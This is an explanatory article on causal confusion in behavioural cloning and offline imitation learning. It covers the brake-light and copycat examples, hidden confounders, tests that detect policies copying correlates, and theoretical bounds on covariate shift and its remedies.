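# Remedies for causal confusion in imitation and offline learning

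## What causal confusion is and where it comes from

Imitation learning trains a system to perform a task from examples of an expert's behaviour. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning to train a policy (a rule that maps observations to actions) to predict what the expert did. For example, a neural network can learn to predict a driver's steering and braking from recorded camera images. Given N recorded pairs of an observation oᵢ and an expert action aᵢ, training searches for the network parameters θ that maximise Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ), the total log-probability that the policy π assigns to the expert's actions. This objective does not account for the consequences of each action.

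Causal confusion is a fault in policies trained by imitation or offline learning, where the policy relies on something correlated with the expert's action instead of what caused it. Such a policy predicts the expert's actions well on recorded data but fails when it acts. Some papers call this causal misidentification.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a thought experiment in which two networks of identical design learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, yet on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake only when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, but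 A uses it as if it were the cause. The light is a nuisance variable, an observed feature that correlates with the expert's action in the demonstrations but does not influence it. Model A drives worse than model B despite having strictly more information, which de Haan and colleagues regard as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

An effect of braking can predict braking because drivers hold the brake for a while. Suppose a recorded drive has 100 frames and a pedestrian is in view from frame 41 to frame 60. The driver brakes in exactly those frames, and the brake light follows the pedal with a delay of one frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" then agrees with the driver in 98 frames. It is wrong at frame 61, which hardly matters, and at frame 41, when the driver has to react to the pedestrian.

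In most supervised learning, this would be a minor problem. A photograph classifier can rely on a correlate as long as new photographs come from the same source as the old ones, because the correlate still holds there. In driving, however, each action affects what the car meets next. During a rollout (one run in which the policy chooses the actions itself), the policy's own braking controls the brake light. The light is off when the car sets out, so the policy does not brake and the light stays off. The policy therefore never brakes, even though its rule was right 98% of the time on the recordings.

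This is called covariate shift, a difference between the observations in the training data and those met in use, caused here by the learner's own actions. It affects behavioural cloning even without a misleading correlate. Small errors lead the policy into states that the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*). Causal confusion makes the problem worse because the correlation the policy relies on can disappear as soon as the policy takes over.

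### The causal graph and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. De Haan and colleagues draw one for imitation. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the features of the current observation (pedestrian, road, dashboard light and so on), let A be the expert's current action, and let Z be the previous observation and action. Arrows run from Z to every feature, since the past affects the whole present scene. Only some features, such as the pedestrian but not the dashboard light, have an arrow to A. The light and the action still correlate because Z influences both. If the driver was braking a moment ago, the light is on, and the pedestrian who made the driver brake is probably still there, so the driver is probably still braking.

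To separate the two kinds of feature one needs the difference between observing a value and setting it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain it with a farm. The season influences both how long a lawn sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and sprinkler and rain both make the pavement slippery. Someone who observes that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, and hence about the rain. Someone who walks over and sets the sprinkler to ten minutes learns nothing about either. Causal inference writes the second case as do(X), an intervention: setting a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the graph, an intervention deletes the arrows that point into the variable and leaves all the others in place. With t for the season, d for the sprinkler, r for the rain and s for slipperiness,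 the distribution under intervention is

p(t, r, s | do(d)) = p(t) p(r | t) p(s | d, r).

The factor p(d | t), by which the season governed the sprinkler, has dropped out.

The same operation shows that the dashboard light has no effect on braking, despite their strong correlation. In the invented drive, the light is on in 20 frames and the driver brakes in 19 of them, so p(brake | light on) is 0.95, while p(brake | light off) is 1 in 80. Suppose a mechanic wires the light to a switch and flips it without regard to the traffic. The driver still brakes for pedestrians in 20 frames out of 100, so p(brake | do(light on)) and p(brake | do(light off)) are both 0.2. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy must get p(A | do(X)) right to survive covariate shift, since a shift in the observations amounts to an intervention on them. They also prove that a learner that matches this quantity for every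 X must have the correct set of arrows into A, provided that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph.

For a single feature such as the light, p(A | X) and p(A | do(X)) can differ greatly. For the whole observation, they are equal wherever the recordings contain that observation, because in this graph the past affects the action only through the current features. The demonstrations therefore contain the right rule, but all the evidence that favours the pedestrian over the light is in frames 41 and 61, and ignoring those two frames barely raises a policy's training loss. This is partly why researchers dispute whether the problem is fundamentally causal. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), for example, attributes classic failures of imitation to covariate shift caused by feedback.

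### How the problem got its name

Engineers encountered causal confusion long before anyone described it in causal terms. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a half-metre toy truck to steer around obstacles, using recordings they made in the winter of 2003–04. Their network had no memory and took one pair of camera images at a time. Several successive frames would have made nearby obstacles easier to detect, but they would also have revealed the truck's current rate of turn. Because steering changes smoothly, that rate is an excellent predictor of the next steering angle. The researchers reasoned that a network given successive frames would keep turning at its current rate, and the truck would "turn in circles". They give this as an argument for their design but report no experiment testing it.

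Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, describe the same problem in a network for driving full-sized cars, built at Waymo from about 60 days of human driving. One of the network's inputs was a trail of the car's own recent positions. During training that trail comes from the expert, and the network can do well by extending it. For example, it may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail already shows the car slowing down, in which case it will never stop when it drives alone. To prevent this, the researchers deleted the trail, apart from the car's current position, in half of the training examples, so that the network had to rely on the rest of the scene. How much this helped is unknown, because every model they tested was trained this way.

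De Haan and colleagues named the problem the next year and produced it deliberately. They took standard control tasks (a car that must climb out of a valley, a simulated one-legged hopper, three Atari games) and added the previous action to the observation. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without the previous action, and all of them reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. Without the previous action, the policies' rewards approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, but with it, the policies needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the held-out expert actions better than the policy that didn't, but played worse.

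Causal confusion interests alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, because good behaviour in training does not show which variable the learner acts on. Two policies can pass every test taken from the expert's own runs and behave differently only when one of them chooses the actions instead of the expert.

The benchmarks are artificial, since de Haan and colleagues planted the correlate themselves. As a more natural example, they cite work by Wang and colleagues on driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which compared a policy that received the car's past positions with one that did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving data better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove worse, averaging 6.49 collisions against 3.38, and 2.94 interventions against 1.30. The spread around these averages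 is wide, and the causal interpretation is de Haan and colleagues' own, but the pattern matches what LeCun and colleagues had feared. *GABRIL* (2025), which introduces a remedy based on where human players look, still describes causal confusion as a common problem in training neural networks.

### Three sources

Much depends on where the misleading information sits, because the cure differs accordingly.

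The simplest source is an observed nuisance variable. The image shows both the dashboard light and the pedestrian, and the policy uses the light. Because the learner has access to everything the expert acted on, withholding the light would be enough, as the mask does for model B. But it is hard to know what to withhold, since recordings do not label causes and nuisances, and the strength of a correlation is a poor guide. In the valley-car task, de Haan and colleagues measured how much each input reveals about the expert's action. The planted nuisance carried 0.654 bits, while the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707.

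Even when no single input reveals the previous action, a policy can often recover it from the history of observations. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the result the copycat problem, a form of causal confusion in which the policy predicts the previous action instead of responding to the scene. They expect it when the expert's actions correlate strongly over time and past actions are easy to recover from the observations. Their example is a driver at a red light, who brakes in every frame until the light turns green and then accelerates in every frame. A policy that repeats the last action matches the driver in every frame except the one where braking changes to accelerating, so on the road it would stay stopped at the green light indefinitely.

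Withholding the history has a serious drawback here, because the frames that reveal the previous action also carry information the policy needs. A single image, for example, does not show how fast the car ahead is moving. Wen and colleagues add that the experiments of de Haan and colleagues all belong to this family, because the planted variable was always the previous action. That is fair, since the dashboard light also records the last action. In practice, the cases differ in whether that record sits in one place, where someone could delete it, or is spread across the whole sequence of images.

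A hidden confounder is a variable that the learner does not observe and that influences both the expert's action and either the learner's observations or the outcome. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film a motorway from above. The recordings show the cars' positions and speeds but not their tail lights, which the drivers behind respond to.

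In a toy version with yes-or-no variables, the right action depends jointly on the traffic situation Z and the tail light L, and L is determined by Z and a coin toss. The expert sees both Z and L and always earns the full reward of 1. Someone who knows only Z sees the expert take each action half the time, whatever Z is. A clone that reproduces these frequencies perfectly chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average, and more recordings of this kind would not improve it. Zhang and colleagues also state when plain behavioural cloning is sound: the learner must observe every direct cause of the expert's action, and no unobserved confounder may affect that action.

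Research on causal confusion in the narrow sense has mostly assumed, implicitly, that the environment has no hidden variables. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) points this out, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the research in much the same way. Shao and colleagues divide hidden confounders according to whether the expert can see them. In their example, a learner imitates how an airline prices its tickets. The pricing staff know about seasonal patterns and outside events that are missing from the data, and a learner may be able to infer some of this from the sequence of past prices. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the final price, but the staff do not know them when they set the profit margin. These costs add noise to the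 record of what the staff intended, so a learner that reproduces this noise is imitating something the staff did not decide.

A hidden variable can also make a sensible-looking input misleading. In one of the simulated tasks in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a four-legged robot must navigate a windy maze, and the wind disturbs its compass. Policies that use the compass reading respond to the wind's effect as if it were the robot's heading, so they turn into walls when the wind changes direction. The causal methods in the comparison leave out the compass and learn to navigate by position, joint angles and velocities.

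## Testing whether a policy copies a correlate

Since held-out error cannot reveal causal confusion, any test for it needs something more: rollouts, altered inputs or access to the network's internal features.

### Comparing held-out error with rollouts

The easiest test uses rollouts that most engineers would run anyway. An engineer trains two policies of the same design on the same demonstrations, one with the suspect input and one without it, then measures how well each predicts held-out expert data and how well each performs when it acts. If the policy with the extra input predicts the expert better but performs worse, it may be copying a correlate.

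The *Grand Theft Auto V* results that de Haan and colleagues cite come from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), where Wang, Devin and colleagues were looking for a good input format, not studying causal confusion. Their expert was the game's navigation system, which supplied 2.5 million frames of driving. The policies received a dashcam image and an overhead view of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead view also showed the car's recent path or a coarse road map. Each policy drove ten runs in each of eight places absent from the training data. If the car got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over.

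| Overhead view shows | Held-out error | Distance between takeovers | Takeovers per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and pedestrians | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| The same, plus the car's past path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| The same, plus a road map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 2.99 ± 4.49 | 4.12 ± 4.42 |

The paper calls the held-out error "perplexity", but it is a negative log-likelihood (perplexity cannot be below 1). The distances between takeovers are also longer than the takeover rates suggest, since 1.30 takeovers per 100 m would be one every 77 m. Averaging over runs of very different quality could explain this.

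The past path lowered the held-out error by 16%, but it nearly halved the distance between takeovers and nearly doubled the collisions. Always keeping north at the top of the overhead view also lowered the error, from 0.969 to 0.853, but raised collisions from 2.46 to 6.60. The road map made driving worse without improving the held-out error, so that result gives no reason to suspect a shortcut.

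A crossing alone does not show what caused it. Wang and colleagues attribute theirs to the tendency of behavioural cloning to overfit to the expert's data. That explanation also fits the results, because a policy that drives imperfectly produces past paths unlike any in the recordings, and it might respond badly to them even if it does not copy a correlate.

The paired testbeds of de Haan and colleagues leave less room for doubt because the researchers added the correlate themselves. In the valley-car and hopper tasks, the input includes the previous action at a position unknown to the learner, and the control version has random noise there instead. The two networks' inputs are therefore the same size and differ only in the information at that position. In the Atari games, the control is the original image. In Pong, the rankings crossed, and the policy that predicted better played worse.

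Engineers can plant a correlate in their own task to check whether their tests would catch a known fault. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) sets the correlation between irrelevant parts of the starting state and the goal to 0.9 in the training data, then removes it at test time. An ordinary cloned network had a test error of 7.0, compared with 3.2 for the same network with the paper's remedy.

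The comparison's main weakness is that it can miss copying when the suspect input is also useful. Wen and colleagues trained policies on six simulated robot tasks in which a single observation gave the joint positions but not the velocities. Adding the previous observation raised the average reward in five of the six. For a two-legged walker it rose from 363 to 592, still far below the expert's 2,428. By their next measure, the policies given both observations were copying in all six tasks.

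The comparison also requires an environment that responds to the policy, and recorded traffic doesn't respond. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) introduces a simulator and a causal benchmark for testing driving planners this way.

### Predicting the next action from past actions

If a policy repeats itself, its past actions should predict its next one unusually well. To measure this, record the actions from a set of rollouts and train a small network to predict each action from the ones before it, without any observations. Measure the mean squared error on rollouts that the small network did not train on. Then do the same with the expert's demonstrations. The action predictability ratio is

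(error in predicting the expert's actions) / (error in predicting the policy's actions).

A value above 1 means that the policy's actions follow from its past actions more closely than the expert's do. The test needs no reward signal or expert queries, and it can reuse the rollouts from the previous comparison.

Wen and colleagues used the nine preceding actions as input. On the hopper task, the error was 8.60 × 10⁻³ for the expert and 1.07 × 10⁻³ for the clone, a ratio of about 8. The table gives the ratios calculated from their figures for five of the six tasks. The errors within a row share one scale, so the scale cancels in the ratio. The last columns are for policies trained with their remedy, which makes the previous action harder to recover from the network's features.

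| Task | Expert's error | Clone's error | Ratio | Ratio after remedy | Reward before / after | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8.60 | 1.07 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 293 / 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 6.93 | 0.18 | 38.5 | 5.2 | 565 / 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | 1.46 | 0.32 | 4.6 | 0.5 | −64 / −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 2.47 | 0.46 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 592 / 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 9.81 | 2.97 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 820 / 1,250 | 1,336 |

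Papers differ in how they compute the measure. Wen and colleagues plot the logarithm of the ratio, so the neutral value in their graph is 0. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) use the plain ratio but predict from only one past action. They find values well below 1 for diffusion policies. Ratios are comparable only when they are computed from the same number of past actions.

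A high ratio is evidence of copying but not proof, because other things can raise it, such as noise in the expert's actions. Suppose the expert and the clone follow the same rule, and past actions predict that rule with an error of 1. If a trembling hand adds random variation of 7 to the expert's actions, the expert's error is at least 8 while the clone's stays at 1. The ratio is then at least 8, even though the clone copies nothing.

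Another reason is that a policy that has already failed tends to be predictable. A robot lying on the ground or a car stuck against a wall may produce the same action indefinitely, regardless of how it got there. Wen and colleagues found that higher ratios went with lower rewards across their tasks, but this could be because copying causes failure or because failure causes repetition. Their observations of individual runs help distinguish the two. Some clones in the HalfCheetah task never began to move from rest, and a walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Computing the ratio only on the part of each run before anything goes wrong would remove some of the ambiguity. Computing it for a policy that receives a single observation and cannot recover the previous action would also help, because if that policy's ratio is just as high, copying is not the explanation.

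The ratio also does not detect reliance on correlates other than past actions. A policy that chooses its action by the colour of the background could have a ratio of exactly 1.

### Changing the suspect feature alone

A more direct test is to intervene on the policy's input by changing only the suspect feature, then see whether the policy's action changes. This can be done without rollouts by editing recorded observations, but it requires knowing what to edit and being able to edit it without altering anything else.

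In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), Chuang, Yang and colleagues tested whether driving policies were repeating their last action. The policies drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, using the current camera frame and the six before it. Chuang and colleagues replaced the six earlier frames with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. A policy that repeats its last action should then choose to stay stopped. The researchers took the recorded moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, and counted how often the edit made the policy choose to stop.

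An ordinary clone stopped in 40.88% of these cases. A policy trained with extra weight on the frames where the expert's action changes stopped in 22.96%, and one trained with the paper's remedy stopped in 16.18%. Comparing the clone with and without history would not have revealed the problem, because history was useful. In dense traffic in the training town, the clone completed an average of 34.1 routes with history and 13.1 without it.

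Chuang and colleagues treat every such stop as an error, which is a little too strict. Freezing the frames also hides everyone else's movement, so a car about to clear the junction looks parked in it. The policies were not given their speed either, and a sensible driver who believes their own car is stationary might act differently from one who knows it is moving. The difference between 41% and 16% is therefore more informative than the 16% alone.

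*ReCCoVER* (2022), a method for agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards instead of demonstrations), tests whether an agent does badly after a feature is changed because it relied on a shortcut or because the change made the task harder. It changes a feature in a critical state, then runs the agent from there, along with policies trained on subsets of the features. If one of these policies does significantly better than the agent, the altered situation was manageable, and the agent's reliance on the wrong feature is the likely cause. The method requires training the alternative policies.

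With a physical robot, arranging the scene can be easier than editing the images. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulls a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book is stacked on top. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with a particular background colour. The test kept the background white, the colour that went with horizontal pulling, and varied the number and position of the other books. The policy succeeded in only 44% of trials. It often pulled horizontally when there was a book on top, and the top book fell. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%.

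A fuller test would use both backgrounds, each with and without a stacked book. A policy that relies on colour should fail mainly in the two combinations that were rare in the demonstrations, whereas a generally unskilled policy should fail in all four.

Changing a feature and checking whether the policy's action changes can detect reliance only on features someone thought to change. The test can also miss a shortcut that has two sources. If both the dashboard brake light and the car's past positions reveal the last action, changing the light alone may have no effect, because the policy can still infer the last action from the positions. A changed action shows that the policy uses the feature, but not that using it is a mistake. Using the brake light is clearly a mistake, but for an unfamiliar feature someone still has to establish what the expert responds to.

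### Reading the network's internal features

A probe is a small model trained to predict one variable from a network's internal features. Training it requires access to those features and to the true value of the variable.

One test is to check how well the previous action can be predicted from a policy's features. Some information about the previous action is unavoidable because consecutive actions are similar. Wen and colleagues therefore predicted the hopper's previous action from the current action alone, with an error of 5.00 × 10⁻³, and used this as a baseline. Adding the clone's features reduced the error to 0.38 × 10⁻³, so the features contained much information about the previous action that the current action did not provide. When they instead added features from a policy trained with the main part of their remedy, the error was 5.97 × 10⁻³, no better than the baseline.

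A policy can encode information without acting on it. Chuang and colleagues used a probe to predict the previous action from their driving policies, and it was almost as accurate on the reweighted policy as on the ordinary clone (an error of 5.04 × 10⁻² against 4.83 × 10⁻²). Yet the reweighted policy stopped far less often when they froze the history. When probing a policy and editing its input give conflicting results, editing the input is the better guide to behaviour.

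A probe can also test whether the features still track the state of the task once the policy is acting. For example, a robot entering a code has to remember how many buttons it has pressed. A researcher can train a probe to read that number from the features on expert runs, then test it on other expert runs and on the policy's own rollouts. If the probe is accurate on the expert runs but poor on the rollouts, the features encoded the count through something that holds only when the expert acts. Testing on expert runs alone can be misleading. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) added a training objective that improved probe accuracy on expert runs but reduced it on rollouts from 86% to 18%.

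The true count is available in a simulator without manual labeling, but on a real robot a person may have to label the rollouts. A drop in accuracy also does not show which correlate is responsible.

### Repeating the tests after a remedy

Held-out error should not be the measure of a remedy's success, because it may well rise even when the remedy works. In Wen and colleagues' walker task, the error rose from 0.0136 to 0.0229 while the reward more than doubled, so choosing between the two policies by validation loss would have kept the one that copies.

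The other tests need fresh rollouts from the new policy, and both the action predictor and the probe need retraining. A predictor fitted to the old policy will predict the new one's actions poorly, which would make the remedy look better than it is. The number of past actions, the size of the predictor and the set of edited scenes should stay the same.

A remedy should bring the ratio close to 1 rather than minimise it, since the expert's actions also depend on one another. The ratio is also a poor substitute for the reward. After the remedy, the humanoid's ratio fell from 38.5 to 5.2, but its reward rose only from 565 to 671, far below the expert's 4,963. HalfCheetah reached 94% of the expert's reward with its ratio still at 1.8.

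If a remedy trains the network so that a probe cannot recover the previous action, a good result on the same kind of probe is weak evidence that the policy has stopped copying that action, because the network was trained to produce that result. Edited inputs and rollouts are more independent checks. Repeating the edits for other suspect features is also useful, since a policy that can no longer use one correlate may now use another.

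## When more demonstrations are enough and when they are not

Recording more demonstrations sometimes fixes causal confusion. When de Haan and colleagues gave policies the previous action as an extra input, some needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, and others never matched them. Whether more data helps depends on why the policy relies on the wrong variable, and researchers disagree about the reason.

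### Is the problem causal?

De Haan and colleagues described the previous observation and action as a confounder. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues disagree in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, because the learner in these testbeds observes every variable. By the standard definition, an observation X and an action A are confounded only if p(A | do(X)) differs from p(A | X), and here the two are equal. Cloning then converges on the expert's policy, given unlimited data, demonstrations that cover every state, and a class of policies that contains the expert's. If a clone fails, at least one of those conditions does not hold. They attribute such failures to covariate shift, driven by feedback between the learner's mistakes and its inputs.

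The case for a causal reading is that a network can rely on a single feature, such as the dashboard light, that is confounded even though the whole observation is not. Covariate shift explains why errors grow once the policy acts, but not which inputs will cause trouble. The causal graph identifies these as the inputs with no arrow to the expert's action.

One result from de Haan and colleagues fits both readings. They also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which runs the policy during training and trains it to behave like the expert. Adding the previous action to the input made no significant difference to GAIL's rewards. GAIL uses no causal graph, which suggests that correcting the shift is enough. However, each run of the policy is also an intervention, and GAIL needed about 1,500 runs on the hopper task, while the causal method needed tens.

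Spencer and colleagues also repeated some of the experiments with stronger optimisation and different networks. They trained clones on 25 expert runs, with and without the previous action, and averaged the rewards over seven random seeds.

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
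| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

The MountainCar result counts most against the causal account, because MountainCar was one of the original testbeds and the extra input did no harm there. With the extra input, the walker's average reward fell by 17%, but rewards varied so much between seeds (a spread of ±1,491) that the drop may be due to chance. The comparison leaves out the hopper and the Atari games, so it does not settle what happened there.

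The two sides disagree more about what to call the problem than about how to handle it. Both accept that a clone can fail with finite data. In the invented drive from the first section, only 2 frames in 100 are evidence for braking in response to the pedestrian rather than the brake light. Ten thousand frames would include 200 such frames, enough for a flexible network to learn the right rule.

Both also accept that a restricted policy can fail however much data it is trained on. Suppose the network recognises pedestrians poorly, so that braking for them gives the wrong action in 5% of frames, while braking when the light is on gives the wrong action in only 2%. If the network can learn only one of these rules, training will favour the light. More recordings will not change that, because the frames where following the light is wrong will still be only 2% of the data.

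As a third point of agreement, Spencer and colleagues concede that hidden confounders can make cloning fail even with infinite data, and that the causal description is correct in those cases.

### Three regimes

To compare remedies, suppose that a run lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the policy's action differs from the expert's. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the states in the expert's runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic guarantee for a clone: its expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. (Spencer and colleagues restate this theorem with the error measured on the learner's own states, apparently a misprint.)

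One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other comes from the number of steps that mistake can spoil. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the informal argument. The first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a policy that never recovers incurs a loss on all T − t + 1 remaining steps, including step t. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a clone makes an average of one mistake per run on the expert's states, but this calculation gives an expected loss of about 368 steps when the clone acts for itself.

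Ross and colleagues cite an example closer to the copycat problem, in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. For the same T and ε, their formula gives about 284 mistakes.

How much better a clone does than these worst cases depends on two further quantities. The first, u, is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. It is small when mistakes are easy to undo and can be as large as T when they are not. The second, C, is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. Spencer and colleagues use C to distinguish three regimes.

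In the easy regime, the expert is realizable, meaning that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy. As the amount of data grows, the error ε tends to zero, and so the extra cost does too. Here they advise collecting as much data as possible and using a flexible network.

In the middle, "Goldilocks" regime, the learner is misspecified, meaning no policy in its class matches the expert everywhere. Limited inputs, regularisation or poor optimisation can cause this. But the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner will reach, so C is finite. A clone's extra cost is then at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε.

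In the hard regime, the learner is misspecified and reaches states that the expert never visited. The recordings don't show how to recover from those states, so C is infinite and only the T²ε guarantee remains. The alternative is DAgger, in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches. Its bound is uTε, where ε is now the error on those states.

| Situation | Method | Extra cost at most | With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001, C = 10, u = 1 |
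|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified, some states unvisited | Cloning | T²ε | 1,000 |
| Misspecified, density ratio at most C | Cloning | TCuε | 10 |
| Misspecified, expert labels the learner's states | DAgger | uTε | 1 |

The first figure guarantees nothing, since the total cost of a 1,000-step run cannot exceed 1,000. The last figure is a little optimistic, because a policy with an error of 0.001 on the expert's states may have a higher error on the wider range of states it reaches itself. DAgger's advantage also depends on u. If a mistake takes 20 steps to undo, the last two figures become 200 and 20. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is no better than the clone's. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during learning.

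An engineer cannot determine C or u from a dataset alone, but can get a rough idea of the regime by training the policy on a quarter, half and all of the demonstrations and comparing the rollouts. If performance is still rising with the full set, more demonstrations will probably help. If it has levelled off, the engineer can try a larger network or better inputs to test whether the policy class was the limit. If neither helps, and failed rollouts end in situations unlike any in the demonstrations, more demonstrations of the same kind are unlikely to help.

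### Correcting the shift with a simulator

In the middle regime the recordings contain the right evidence, but in the wrong proportions. Spencer and colleagues propose to correct this with ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), a family of algorithms that needs a simulator but no new expert queries. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the states it visits.
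2. For each state in the demonstrations, estimate how much more often the learner visits it than the expert did.
3. Multiply that state's training loss by this ratio.
4. Add the reweighted losses to those from earlier rounds, retrain, and repeat.
5. Keep the policy that does best on validation.

In the invented drive, the clone that relies on the brake light never brakes, so its light is always off. Assume the pedestrian still appears in 20 frames out of 100. The clone encounters "pedestrian in view, light off" 20 times per 100 frames, while the recordings contain it once, at frame 41. That frame therefore gets a weight of 20, and the frames with the light on get a weight of zero. The rule "brake when the light is on" now has a weighted error of 20% instead of 2%. The imperfect pedestrian detector still has an error of about 5% if its mistakes are spread evenly, so training now selects the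 detector.

The extra cost of this version is at most uT(ε + γ), where ε is now the reweighted error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. In the worked example, perfect ratios would lower the bound from 10 to 1, but with a γ of 0.005 it would be 6. Ratios are hard to estimate for camera images, and a few very large ones can dominate training. Spencer and colleagues suggest raising each ratio to a power between 0 and 1 to reduce this effect.

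Another method in the family ignores the expert's individual actions and trains the policy to reach next states that resemble the expert's. This removes the need for a finite C, but the learner must be able to recover within one step. In an example where recovery takes k steps, both cloning and ALICE fall back to an error of order T²ε, while DAgger achieves kTε.

The paper gives a sound theoretical argument for ALICE but no experimental results. Spencer and colleagues report scores only for cloning, ALICE's starting point, and cloning did so well on the standard benchmarks that it left little to improve. They conclude that the benchmarks are too easy and call for new ones in which the learner cannot fully represent the expert but the demonstrations still cover enough states. They believe that real applications often fall in this middle regime, but they call this speculation.

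Later theory supports using a simulator when the learner is misspecified. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) argues that a learner that must make some mistakes has to interact with the environment to find out which ones seriously hurt its performance. It also proves that practising only from the expert's states is not always best. If the expert can walk a tightrope and the learner cannot, the learner should also practise from states reached by good policies it is able to carry out.

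### When the learner can represent the expert

The quadratic bound long suggested that cloning was inherently worse than querying the expert on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is largely untrue for realizable experts. They study clones trained with the usual log-probability objective. Let the total reward of a run lie between 0 and R, let the class contain |Π| policies including the expert's, and let the expert always choose the same action in the same state. After n recorded runs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

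8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The bound does not depend on the number of steps, T, except through R if longer runs earn more reward. With a million policies, δ = 0.01, R = 1,000 and 10,000 recorded runs, the shortfall is at most about 15. The older analysis has an extra factor of T, so it would guarantee nothing for runs of 1,000 steps.

The improvement comes from counting runs that contain a mistake instead of counting mistakes. An error rate of 0.001 over runs of 1,000 steps could mean that one run in a thousand goes wrong throughout, or that mistakes are scattered over about 63% of runs. The harm is very different, but ε is the same. A deterministic expert and the clone follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. Foster and colleagues prove that this chance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The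 brake-light rule does much worse by this measure than by its 2% error rate, because it disagrees with the driver in every drive that contains a pedestrian.

The result requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as almost all practical networks do. If each step had its own policy, the quadratic growth would return, and querying the expert could help. With shared parameters, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of querying improves on cloning across all realizable problems. Experts who vary their actions at random are harder to imitate. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows with T² again, even with expert queries.

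Foster and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. On a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider, longer runs did not noticeably increase the clone's shortfall relative to the expert, once the rewards were scaled to a fixed range. The shortfall did grow with length on a task that required closing a sequence of brackets, which they attribute to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences. Every clone had the same architecture as its expert, so it could always represent the expert's policy. A model trained to drive a car by imitating a human may not be able to represent the driver's policy. When the policy class does not contain the expert, their general bound for ordinary classification includes a term RTε₀, where ε₀ is the lowest error any policy in the class can achieve on the expert's states. This term does not depend on n, so more demonstrations do not reduce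 it.

### When the learner is too small to copy the expert

A misspecified learner may still match the expert's performance without choosing the same actions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that can represent the expert's value function, which is the expected total reward from taking an action and then following the expert. This function can be much simpler than the policy. For example, if two routes are equally fast, a clone has to predict which one the expert will take, while a learner that compares values can take either.

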